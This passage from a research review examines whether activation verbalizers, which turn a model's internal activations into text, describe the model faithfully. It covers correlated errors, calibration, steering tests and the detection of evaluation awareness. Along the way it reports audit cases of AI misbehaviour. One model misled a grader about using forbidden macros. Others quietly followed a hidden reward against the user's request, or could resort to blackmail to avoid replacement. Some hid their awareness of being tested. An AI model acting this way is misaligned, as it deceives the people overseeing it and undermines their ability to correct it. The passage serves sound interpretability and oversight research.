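The text supported claims about themes more often than claims about specific details. One reason is that a theme is true of more texts than a detail is, so a guessed theme is more likely to be right. In the earlier invented example, 200 texts concerned a dynasty and only two named King Sejong. A verbalizer that recovered the dynasty and then guessed "Sejong" would be wrong 99% of the time. Activations also seem to hold the gist better than the details, as Dingeto's probes suggested.

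A theme can therefore be right even if the verbalizer took little from the activation. To find out how much it took, we would need to know how often a description's themes fit another text from the same collection.

Most of the false claims were still related to the text. In the Korean example, the NLA's description included a reference to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" that was not in the text. This is the Korean title of the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty, the royal court's official chronicles. If a language model has recovered only "Korean historical records", this title is one of the most likely names for it to write next. A reader who knows Korean history might find the claim more believable than other readers would, because the chronicles are an obvious source for such a text.

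The reconstruction reward may favour related false claims over unrelated ones, since the related ones seemed to help the reconstructor more. If so, the errors that remain after training would tend to be those readers find hardest to notice.

Some of these errors may still describe the activation correctly, since Claude may well have associated the text with the Sillok while processing it. But the description presents the Sillok as something the text mentions.

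### Why do readers accept a plausible account?

Šekrst and Geld use Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, the claim that a model is "deciding to soften bad news" is plausible but may be false. A description written in a private code could be accurate even if readers couldn't understand it. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, so a description may be right about part of a process.

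People have similar trouble explaining their own judgments. According to Šekrst and Geld, Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. Instead, people base their explanations on the context and on general beliefs about how people decide, and these explanations can be coherent and confident. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that this evidence compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, so it couldn't show what any particular person had access to.

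In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and in some trials the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers later compared the wording of these explanations with that of genuine ones and found few systematic differences. They could identify the false explanations only because they had a separate record of each choice.

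This shows that careful reading may fail to separate true accounts from invented ones. It doesn't show how often verbalizers' descriptions are wrong, because verbalizers don't work like human introspection. A verbalizer's description may also match a reader's expectations because both come from similar sources. Readers judge a description by their idea of what a model would plausibly think. The verbalizer learned from human writing, and Claude wrote the warm-start summaries by imagining what a model would think.

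### Would the text be as convincing with the wrong activation?

Verbalizers can be tested with something like the secret swap of faces, by replacing the activation and checking whether the description is still as convincing. Šekrst and Geld cite a related test by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who replaced a model's learned weights with random ones. If an explanation method still gives the same output, it can't be explaining anything the model learned.

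Verbalizers need such a control because NLAs and the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues both rescale their input vectors, so even a random vector enters the model at full strength. Several replacements are possible, but each has a weakness.

| Replacement | What it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A random vector | Whether the verbalizer writes a confident description of noise | Real activations are not noise, so strange text here doesn't rule out confident guesses elsewhere |
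| An activation from an unrelated text | How much of the score comes from style and typical answers | A reader who has the original text will notice the wrong subject at once |
| An activation from a text on the same subject | Whether the details depend on the right activation | Some details may be true of both texts |
| An activation from the same words in a different context | Whether the verbalizer uses more than the nearby words | The two activations may differ very little |

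The third replacement is the most useful for testing plausibility, because it produces the kind of error that verbalizers make. A researcher could mix descriptions from correct and swapped activations and ask readers to rate how plausible they sound without seeing the source text. If both groups received the same ratings, sounding right would be no evidence that a description belonged to its activation.

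Some researchers have run parts of this control. Bauer and colleagues' AObench includes the fourth replacement, and their improved oracles did significantly better on it. They also used a swap test as part of the reward when they tried to train out bad answers. Li and colleagues tested their verbalizer on activations from a model that had never learned the relevant facts, and the verbalizer did about as well as before.

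Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used something close to a shuffled control to choose how strongly to inject activations into an NLA. They ran the warm start once with the correct summaries and once with randomized ones. A verbalizer trained on randomized summaries can learn how summaries are usually written, but not which summary belongs to which activation. They then chose the injection strength at which the correct summaries had the largest advantage in training loss over the randomized ones. They describe the measure as imperfect, partly because a larger injected vector also changes the loss at the start of training.

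These tests measure whether the output changes, whether it is accurate or how well training went, but not how convincing people find the text. An output that changes can also still be wrong. Fewer than 1% of AVPO's reconstructions exactly copied its reconstruction of another text, yet many contained wrong details.

### Why are errors about the model's thinking harder to catch?

Anyone with the source text can confirm that the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" isn't in it. A prediction can be checked later against the model's output, and 39.2% of the NLA's story predictions failed that check in Bai's test. A claim about what the model was thinking usually has no text to check it against.

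One case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 contains both kinds of claim. A user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, and the researchers had rigged the calculation tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer.

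Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that Claude had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The timing supports their reading, but someone who expected deception could have read the same words as a confession. The transcript confirms the two numbers but doesn't show what "deception" referred to. A separate analysis of Claude's internal features supported the claim that it had computed the answer in advance, but didn't establish its attitude toward the user.

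Graders can agree on what a description says even when it is wrong about Claude. To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers had a model grade whether each description referred to being tested. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model on 97%, which shows that the model understood the descriptions much as they did.

Wrong descriptions of what a model is thinking can also stay close to the topic. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions as showing evaluation awareness. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA may have picked up the subject rather than a belief that the model was being tested. The researchers could find this explanation by reading the transcripts. In a transcript from an actual safety test, the subject and the belief would be much harder to separate.

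Šekrst and Geld propose using the rate of false claims about the input as a *lower bound* on the rate for claims about thinking, since claims about thinking are harder to verify. But a claim that is harder to verify isn't necessarily more likely to be false, and the true rate could be higher or lower than the rate for claims about the input. It could be lower because a claim like "the model suspects a test" is closer to a theme than to a quotation, and NLAs get themes right most often. It could be higher because Claude had the text when it wrote the warm-start summaries but could only guess at a model's thoughts, so the verbalizer never had reliable examples of claims about thinking.

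## Is agreement between verbalizers evidence that they are right?

Agreement is evidence for a claim, but weak evidence if the verbalizers tend to make the same mistakes. Two descriptions may both mention Pakistan because the activation encodes it, or because both verbalizers associate a name in the text with that country.

As an invented example, suppose a verbalizer states a certain claim 60% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. If the claim is as likely to be true as false beforehand, one assertion raises the odds to 0.6/0.3, or 2 to 1. If two such verbalizers both state the claim, the odds become

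$$\frac{P(\text{both state it} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{both state it} \mid \text{false})}.$$

The result depends on how the two verbalizers' outputs are related.

| Relation between the two verbalizers | Odds when both state the claim | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The second copies the first half of the time | about 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| The second always copies the first | 2 to 1 | 67% |
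| They share every false claim but make true claims independently | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |

Two verbalizers are independent here if, once we know whether the claim is true, one's output doesn't help predict the other's. Copying half of the time removes most of the benefit of a second verbalizer. If the two make all the same false claims, their agreement is weaker evidence than a single verbalizer's assertion.

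Verbalizers can agree and still be wrong when an activation lacks a detail and they fall back on the same guess. In Zhao and colleagues' clinical test, for example, all three verbalizers wrongly named warfarin for the same patient.

Agreement between verbalizers, even independent ones, is evidence only about what the activation represents. If the target model wrongly represents an English speaker as Russian, two good verbalizers will both describe the user as Russian.

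### What do verbalizers have in common?

| Shared source of error | Example | A more independent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | NLAs and most Activation Oracles start as copies of the target model | A verbalizer from another model family |
| Training data | Many oracles learn from Pan and colleagues' questions | Different texts and questions |
| Author of the warm start | Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries for Anthropic's NLAs | Another model, with a different prompt |
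| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 decided which of the Opus NLA's claims were true | People, or an unrelated model, with the source text |

Starting weights matter most when the target model has learned something unusual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA for their modified Claude Haiku 3.5 from the modified model itself. The NLA's training texts didn't mention the fictional Oxford study, but its starting weights already encoded knowledge of it. A second NLA with the same starting weights could also name the study from its weights alone, so its agreement would add little evidence that the description is right.

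Two NLAs can also make the same errors because they share a warm start. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner report that an NLA that started from implausible summaries kept writing implausible statements. Other changes to the summaries had less effect, so a shared warm start doesn't pass on every flaw. The NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B were somewhat robust to irrelevant statements and to a prevailing sentiment in Claude's guesses.

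A verbalizer can be less accurate when its base model differs from the model whose activations it describes. Zhao and colleagues retrained the adapter-based design from *Universal Activation Verbalizer* on their own data and tested it on Llama 3.1's activations. The combined gist and detail score was 0.492 with Llama as the verbalizer, 0.439 with Qwen3-4B and 0.374 with Qwen3-0.6B. The Qwen models are also smaller, so the drop isn't due only to the change of model family. A weaker verbalizer can still be a better check on another verbalizer's description if it is more independent, which is also why Dingeto used a reconstructor that hadn't been trained with the verbalizer.

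Future verbalizers could become less independent of each other. Bauer and colleagues suggest training oracles on questions about topics that recur across many NLA descriptions of the same activation. This might produce better oracles, but they would also learn the NLA's habitual mistakes, so agreement between such an oracle and the NLA would be weaker evidence that they are right.

### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

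*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models picked the same option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

In the Hugging Face data, models with the same architecture agreed on errors about 8 percentage points more often, and models from the same developer about 7 points more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. Choosing two strong models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

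Two verbalizers built from the same target model may tend to make the same mistakes, like two Llama models in the HELM data, one of which seems to be a vision-language version of the other. When both Llama models were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often did not select the correct answer.

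We can use such rates to estimate how much agreement is worth. Say that verbalizers A and B are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, that their successes are independent, and that they give the same wrong answer in a share $s$ of the cases where both are wrong. Then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{A and B agree}) = \frac{ab}{ab + s(1-a)(1-b)}.$$

At the success rates in the earlier example, 35% for A and 15% for B, an answer they agree on is right 49% of the time if $s$ is 10%, but only 14% of the time if $s$ is 60%. Agreement raises the chance that A's answer is right above its usual 35% only if $s < b/(1-b)$, which is about 18% here. If the two verbalizers tend to succeed on the same easy cases, agreement is stronger evidence than the formula implies.

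Nobody seems to have published a value of $s$ for verbalizers. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles from several random seeds and compared their scores, but not their individual answers. Zhao and colleagues ran several verbalizers on the same activations and scored each against the source text. The multiple-choice rates are a poor substitute because free text allows many more wrong answers, while verbalizers for one target model usually have more in common than two arbitrary language models.

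Measuring $s$ would be fairly easy. Researchers could give two verbalizers activations whose contents are known and count the false claims that both make. They could also replace the original activation with one from an unrelated text. Any claims about the original text that both verbalizers still make would have to come from shared tendencies.

A judge model can make a related error by marking mistakes it shares with another model as correct. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models, this error overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same developer. A judge that has the source text, as Haiku did, is less likely to make this error but may still accept a plausible false claim.

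### Are claims that recur across tokens more often true?

A weaker form of agreement comes from running one NLA on neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text. For every claim about the final token, they counted how many of the earlier descriptions also contained it. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

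Recurrence probably helps because a random invention is likely to change from one token to the next, while information that is present often persists. But the descriptions come from the same verbalizer, and neighbouring activations share much of their context, so some inventions may recur too. Some of the effect may also arise because general themes are true more often than details and probably recur more often. Comparing only claims of equal specificity would show how much recurrence itself adds.

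A claim can also recur because it is one of the verbalizer's habits, as the word "book" is in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. Recurrence is therefore more convincing when comparable claims don't also recur.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this comparison when they investigated why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 switched languages. In five transcripts, Claude answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language Claude would switch to well before the switch, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. A general tendency to mention foreign languages can't explain this difference.

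A claim that doesn't recur may still be true. In one safety test, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, and in some transcripts it wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The NLA's descriptions didn't mention this suspicion, even at tokens right next to those statements. The evidence on recurrence also covers only claims about the input text, so we don't know whether recurrence is as good a sign of truth for claims about a model's thinking.

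### Does agreement with a sparse autoencoder confirm a description?

A sparse autoencoder is a more independent check than a second NLA, because it splits the activation into features without writing any text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report generally strong agreement between their NLAs' descriptions and sparse autoencoder features, but say the agreement is hard to measure precisely because the NLAs' claims are often more specific than the features.

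For example, a feature for Korean history would support a description naming King Sejong and one naming King Taejong equally well. In the same evaluations, the NLAs' descriptions contained false claims at a substantial rate even though the features largely supported them. Support from features is therefore better evidence for a description's theme than for its details.

A verbalizer's claim can also be right when a sparse autoencoder has no feature for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for the modified Haiku 3.5 on generic text, at the same layer as the NLA. The autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. The model had learned that idea, and the NLA mentioned it.

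The features also depend on the training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one test on Llama 3 8B with a 131,000-feature dictionary, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Some designs were more stable than others. A claim is therefore better supported when it matches features in several separately trained autoencoders than when it matches a feature in a single run.

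### Can repeated sampling show how confident an oracle should be?

Agreement can also be measured among one oracle's repeated answers to the same question. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether this agreement can serve as a confidence score. The study used four oracles and target models that hid one of twenty secret words. Each oracle answered 6,000 combinations of secret word, prompt and question.

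For each combination, they sampled twenty answers, took the most common word, and used its share of the answers as the confidence. They compared this confidence with the probability the oracle assigned to the word when it answered once, always choosing the most probable next token.

A confidence score is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure how far a score departs from this, Torrielli and colleagues sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

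$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{g=1}^{10} \frac{n_g}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\bigr|,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of answers in group $g$ and $N$ is the total. If a group has an average confidence of 80% but only 60% of its answers are right, its gap is 20 percentage points. A lower error is better.

| Oracle | Calibration error, agreement among 20 answers | Calibration error, word probability |
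|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 14.7% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.7% | 3.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.4% | 15.1% |

Repeated sampling was much better than word probabilities on Qwen3-8B but much worse on Gemma-2-9B. Torrielli and colleagues still recommend it as the safer default for free-text answers because its worst result was better than theirs. Making the sampling more random reduced its error on Gemma-2-9B to 5.4%. As few as five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a suitable amount of randomness, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal may have no such examples.

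A score can have a low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones. If an oracle is right 22% of the time, giving every answer a confidence of 22% would produce no calibration error, but it wouldn't show which answers were right. By AUC, the two methods separated right from wrong answers about equally well on three of the oracles, and sampling did somewhat better on Gemma-2-9B. Asking the oracles to state their confidence as a number was useless, and the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time.

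Stable answers can still be wrong, because repeated sampling reduces only random variation. With more samples, an answer's share approaches the probability that the oracle gives it, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the target model has learned that Mohammad Aziz is French, but the oracle has a 95% chance of answering "Pakistan". About 19 of 20 answers will then be "Pakistan". Even Bauer and colleagues' eight-out-of-ten filter let through some wrong answers.

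In 44% to 64% of Torrielli and colleagues' cases, depending on the oracle, none of the twenty answers contained the correct word. Wrong free-text answers were often generic words like "secret" or "password", and many came from the question the oracle was asked. Two oracles given the same question could easily agree on the same wrong word.

Torrielli and colleagues could sometimes still recover the correct word by having the oracles score all twenty candidate words directly. The correct word ranked first in 23% to 30% of the cases where sampling had never produced it, compared with 5% for guessing. This method requires a list of possible answers. All four oracles were also trained with the same recipe, so other verbalizers may behave differently.

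### What does disagreement tell a reader?

Two descriptions that contradict each other can't both be correct, whether or not the verbalizers are independent. If two descriptions differ without contradicting each other, either at least one is incomplete or false, or the verbalizers were answering different questions, as they partly were in Bai's comparison.

Silence counts as evidence only if the verbalizer would probably have mentioned the claim had it been true. In the invented example, each verbalizer leaves out the claim 40% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false. If one states the claim and an independent second one leaves it out, the odds are

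$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.7} \approx 1.14,$$

or a probability of about 53%. The second verbalizer's silence has almost cancelled the first one's assertion. But if the second is an oracle that received a question about something else, its silence says nothing about the claim, and the probability stays at 67%.

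## Can changing the model's activations or inputs settle a dispute?

Changing the model's activations or inputs can settle a dispute if the two descriptions predict different results and the change does what the researcher intended. If both predict the same result, the experiment gives no reason to prefer either one.

Šekrst and Geld take their standard example from Lindsey and colleagues, who in 2025 asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". One description is that the model first works out the state and then looks up its capital. A rival description is that the model links Dallas directly to Austin, and the Texas feature is a by-product. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as the first description predicts.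 The second description predicts that the answer would still be "Austin".

The target model's behaviour can distinguish these two descriptions even if both lead to the same rebuilt activation and therefore get the same reconstruction score. Nobody trained the target model to agree with the verbalizer's text.

### How does the editing test work?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the two halves of an NLA to turn a change in wording into a change in the target model:

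1. The verbalizer describes an activation $h$.
2. A researcher edits the claim in question and leaves the rest of the text alone.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each version, giving $\tilde{h}_{\text{orig}}$ and $\tilde{h}_{\text{edit}}$.
4. The researcher takes the difference, $\Delta = \tilde{h}_{\text{edit}} - \tilde{h}_{\text{orig}}$.
5. The researcher adds this difference to the target model's activation at the same layer and token, and the model continues writing.

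The last step uses the formula

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \,\|h\|\, \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation. Researchers call this steering. Using the difference should cancel errors that both reconstructions share, which matters because neither matches the original activation exactly.

The formula can also add a vector that is mostly noise, because dividing by $\|\Delta\|$ gives every edit the same strength, even one that hardly moved the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld suggest steering the model only if editing the claim changes the reconstruction, and otherwise counting the claim as unverified.

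### Did the edits change what Claude wrote?

In the couplet about the carrot, the NLA's description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the end of the first line suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, then steered the model at only that token. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

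This shows that the edited words correspond to a direction that affects Claude's writing. It is weaker evidence that Claude had planned to write "rabbit", because a strong enough push towards "mouse" might produce that word whatever Claude had planned. "Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the vector may have promoted the word itself instead of replacing one planned rhyme with another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that possibility. A useful control would add a mouse to the description and leave the rabbit in place. If "rabbit" disappeared from Claude's writing just as often, its disappearance would be weak evidence about the original plan.

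They also tried direct patching, which replaces the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, scaled to the original length. This did not change Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour, but it consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The patch may therefore have failed on Opus because it was applied at the wrong layer, though the plan could also be spread over several tokens or the reconstruction could be too inaccurate.

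The second case came from the audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a variable to its code stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it. To study this kind of reasoning, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewards even numbers, then had a user ask for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but it always gave an odd one when the formula was absent.

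The descriptions mentioned that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and steered Claude at a single token, the closing bracket of the tag around the formula. They averaged the difference over five descriptions of that token, and repeated this ten times with new descriptions. Claude always answered with a number, and it gave odd numbers more often than it did without steering or when the researchers added a random vector.

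The random vector shows that disturbing the activation isn't enough to cause the effect. The edit also contained no word for the new answer, unlike the couplet edit, which contained "mouse", so the effect is less likely to come from a general push towards particular words.

But the result is fragile. Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, including the size of the reward, and on rounding in the computation. The experiment also depended on sampling settings and apparently could not be repeated through Anthropic's public interface.

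Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result as evidence that the description captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker reading, in which the added vector acts much like a sentence in the prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty. On this reading, the state helps cause the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. Steering would have moved all three in the same direction, so the experiment can't show which of them a correct description would name.

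### What can other evidence confirm?

The researchers could change the input for the early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that switched languages. One English prompt that drew a Russian reply mentioned vodka, which might have explained why the descriptions referred to Russian. But Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the references to Russian had begun before "vodka" appeared in the prompt.

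The faulty training data, in which prompts were translated but replies were not, strongly supports the descriptions because the researchers predicted it from them and could easily have found nothing. It is better evidence of where the behaviour came from than of exactly what the activation contains, since "the user is Russian" and "the reply should be in Russian" would both fit the data. A researcher could test between them by steering with each and asking Claude something that depends on the user's background but not on the language of the reply, such as which public holidays to plan around.

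For the rigged calculation tool, the check was an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude read the problem, before it called the tool. Its answer drew on both this earlier result and the tool's 492, but more on the earlier result.

The graph is evidence against a description in which Claude computed 491 only after the tool returned 492, but both sides of a dispute about deception could accept every connection in it. Šekrst and Geld also treat such a graph as a hypothesis until someone changes a feature and the original model responds as predicted.

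### What happens when nobody can observe the answer?

Evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, is harder to check because it leaves no record comparable to faulty training data. A model's written output is an unreliable guide to it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized evaluations more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% versus 12.5%), but remarked on being tested less often when unprompted (2.3% versus 11.0%). Methods for reading awareness from activations also give conflicting results, as in Bai's comparison.

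Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that ought to strengthen or weaken the belief and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed with it. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens in Claude's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test.

The measure exceeded 5% on ten of the sixteen evaluations that were compared with real conversations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic's announcement of the method reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and less than 1% for ordinary use of Claude's website.

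They built a vector from the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. They added it at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average activation length at the middle layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised the model's measured awareness of being tested, and subtracting it lowered that awareness. In an earlier set of nine evaluations, the model showed almost no awareness on six even before any subtraction. On the other three, measured awareness fell steadily as they subtracted more of the vector.

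Claude rewrote the user's messages in eleven evaluations to make them look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. With the rewritten messages, the measure was equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were within the noise.

The steering result is less independent than it looks. If the NLA received activations that still contained the added vector, a change in its descriptions shows that it can detect the vector, but doesn't show that Claude's belief changed. The vector also depends on the prompts used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 such directions for each of ten small open models, using the same tasks but different wordings for "this is a test" and "this is real use". Two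 directions from different wordings were about 68 degrees apart on average, while two from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical. A steering experiment that uses one pair of prompts may therefore partly measure the effect of their wording.

The blackmail test is the exception to the pattern. It was the only evaluation in which Claude's own text mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and the NLA measure was lower than the rate of those mentions. One reason is that a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the passage where Claude says it suspects a test. But sampling can't explain why the descriptions also didn't mention testing right next to such passages.

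The researchers warn that the measure is useful for comparing conditions and not for estimating how strongly Claude believes anything. The arithmetic supports them. If each description independently has a probability $p$ of mentioning a test, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}.$$

A share of 26% would then require only 0.6% of the descriptions to mention one. The true figure is likely higher, because mentions probably cluster in certain transcripts. Even so, taking 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the share without any change in Claude.

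### Would a reaction to artificial prompts look the same?

Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracks only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would have responded the same way as a belief. Both are more common in evaluations than in real conversations, and rewriting evaluations to be realistic removes them.

The objection fits the first and third manipulations best. Formatting alone is a less natural explanation for the steering result, because the steering vector came from an explicit statement about testing. But the vector could have just introduced testing as a topic, and the two real coding sessions that the grader wrongly flagged were about designing evaluations.

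Work on probes shows that the confusion is a practical problem. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) combined two prompt purposes with two formats to make four kinds of prompt. Using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Devbunova trained a standard probe on benchmark questions and casual user requests, and a paired probe on all four kinds.

| Prompt | Standard probe says "evaluation" | Paired probe says "evaluation" |
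|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real request rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual text from an evaluation dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real request, casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe had learned to detect the format. The paired probe's success is harder to interpret. All the casual evaluation prompts were opening lines from one dialogue dataset, so the probe could have learned to detect that dataset. An ordinary opening line may also contain no sign that it is part of a test, so a label that correctly identifies the prompt's source may not match what the model represents.

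Noël found a related problem in a widely used test set. Its "testing" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while its "deployment" examples are real requests. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation still achieved a substantial fraction of the published scores. Neither study tested verbalizers, but a verbalizer could make the same mistake by saying that the model believes it is being tested when the activation reflects only the format of the prompt.

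### Can a specially trained model supply the answer?

Donnelly and colleagues tried to make evaluation awareness visible by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to write the symbol § in its answer when it classifies a prompt as an evaluation. They first trained it on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models, called X100, that behave this way. Further training removed mentions of evaluations and the symbol from its written reasoning. Whether § appears in the answer then serves as the label for each prompt.

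To check what the symbol meant, they told the model in its system prompt that it was an X100 model and added different statements about its situation. The table shows the share of answers that contained the symbol.

| Prompts | No further statement | "Evaluation" | "Not an evaluation" | "Deployment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 98.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
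| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 7.6% |

The exam questions kept their format in every column, so format alone can't explain the drop from 99.7% to 0.1%. But telling the model it was in deployment barely changed the results on those questions. That may be because a deployed model can still be under evaluation, as Donnelly and colleagues point out. Another possibility is that the model learned a rule about the word "evaluation" and follows whatever the prompt states about it.

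Without such a statement, the symbol mostly appears on questions that look like tests. It appeared more often on prompts where the original Qwen model had remarked that a question looked like a test (a rank correlation of 0.42), but slightly less often where Qwen had suspected that the *user* wanted to test it (−0.09). In simulated corporate scenarios such as blackmail, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, even when the prompt announced an evaluation, so it is least useful for the kind of test that auditors worry about most.

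The researchers then gave an Activation Oracle one activation from before the symbol appeared and asked, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They scored how strongly the oracle favoured one option over the other. With the best of 18 combinations of layer and question format, this score separated answers with the symbol from answers without it at a median AUC of 0.632 over four benchmarks.

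As a baseline, the researchers tested the same model with its oracle training switched off. Its AUC on the same combination was 0.362, but this exaggerates the oracle's advantage. An AUC below 0.5 means that the answers tend to be the wrong way round, and reversing them would give about 0.64. With its own best combination, the baseline scored 0.580, so the oracle's training added little.

Linear probes and a method that converts activations into likely words did only slightly better, with medians of 0.661 and 0.717 for the best versions. The comparison covered one trained model and did not include an NLA. The oracle may also have been reporting something different from what the symbol means. If the symbol means "this looks like an exam question", an oracle that correctly reported a belief about deployment would score lower.

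### What test would separate belief from format?

A better test needs prompts for which the competing descriptions predict different results. It should compare three descriptions, because the coding sessions about evaluations show that the topic can also cause an NLA to give a wrong description. The table shows how often we would expect references to a test under each description.

| Prompt | "The model believes it is being tested" | "The model has noticed benchmark formatting" | "The text is about testing" |
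|---|---|---|---|
| A student pastes in an exam-style question and asks for help with it | Seldom | Often | Seldom |
| A casual request, in a folder whose files show that a script will grade the reply | Often | Seldom | Often |
| A casual request for help in designing a test for another model | Seldom | Seldom | Often |
| A casual request about something else | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |

The prompts should otherwise be as alike as possible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, which differ only in wording that indicates evaluation or deployment. Noël's results suggest wording each condition in many ways, since adding tasks doesn't make up for using a single wording. The verbalizer should also read every activation at the same neutral phrase, so that it can't infer the answer from nearby words.

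"Seldom" in the first row can't mean "never", because exam formatting is a sensible reason to suspect a test. The two descriptions still differ, because a belief about being tested should weaken as the student's story becomes more convincing, while a response to the formatting should stay the same.

In the second half of the test, the researcher would change the activation and measure a behaviour that depends on whether the consequences are real, such as how carefully the model checks before deleting files. One edit to the description would change "this is a test" to "this is real use", and another would change "benchmark format" to "casual format". The researcher would steer at the same strength with each of these edits, a random vector, and an edit to an unrelated claim.

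If the belief description is right, the first edit should make the model behave more carefully in both formats, and the second should have little effect. If the model has only detected the format and this guides its behaviour, the second edit should have a larger effect than the first. Even if the first edit has a clear effect, what it changes could be called something other than a belief, such as a representation of the situation, but the two descriptions would then predict the same behaviour in every condition of the test.

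### What does it mean if nothing changes?

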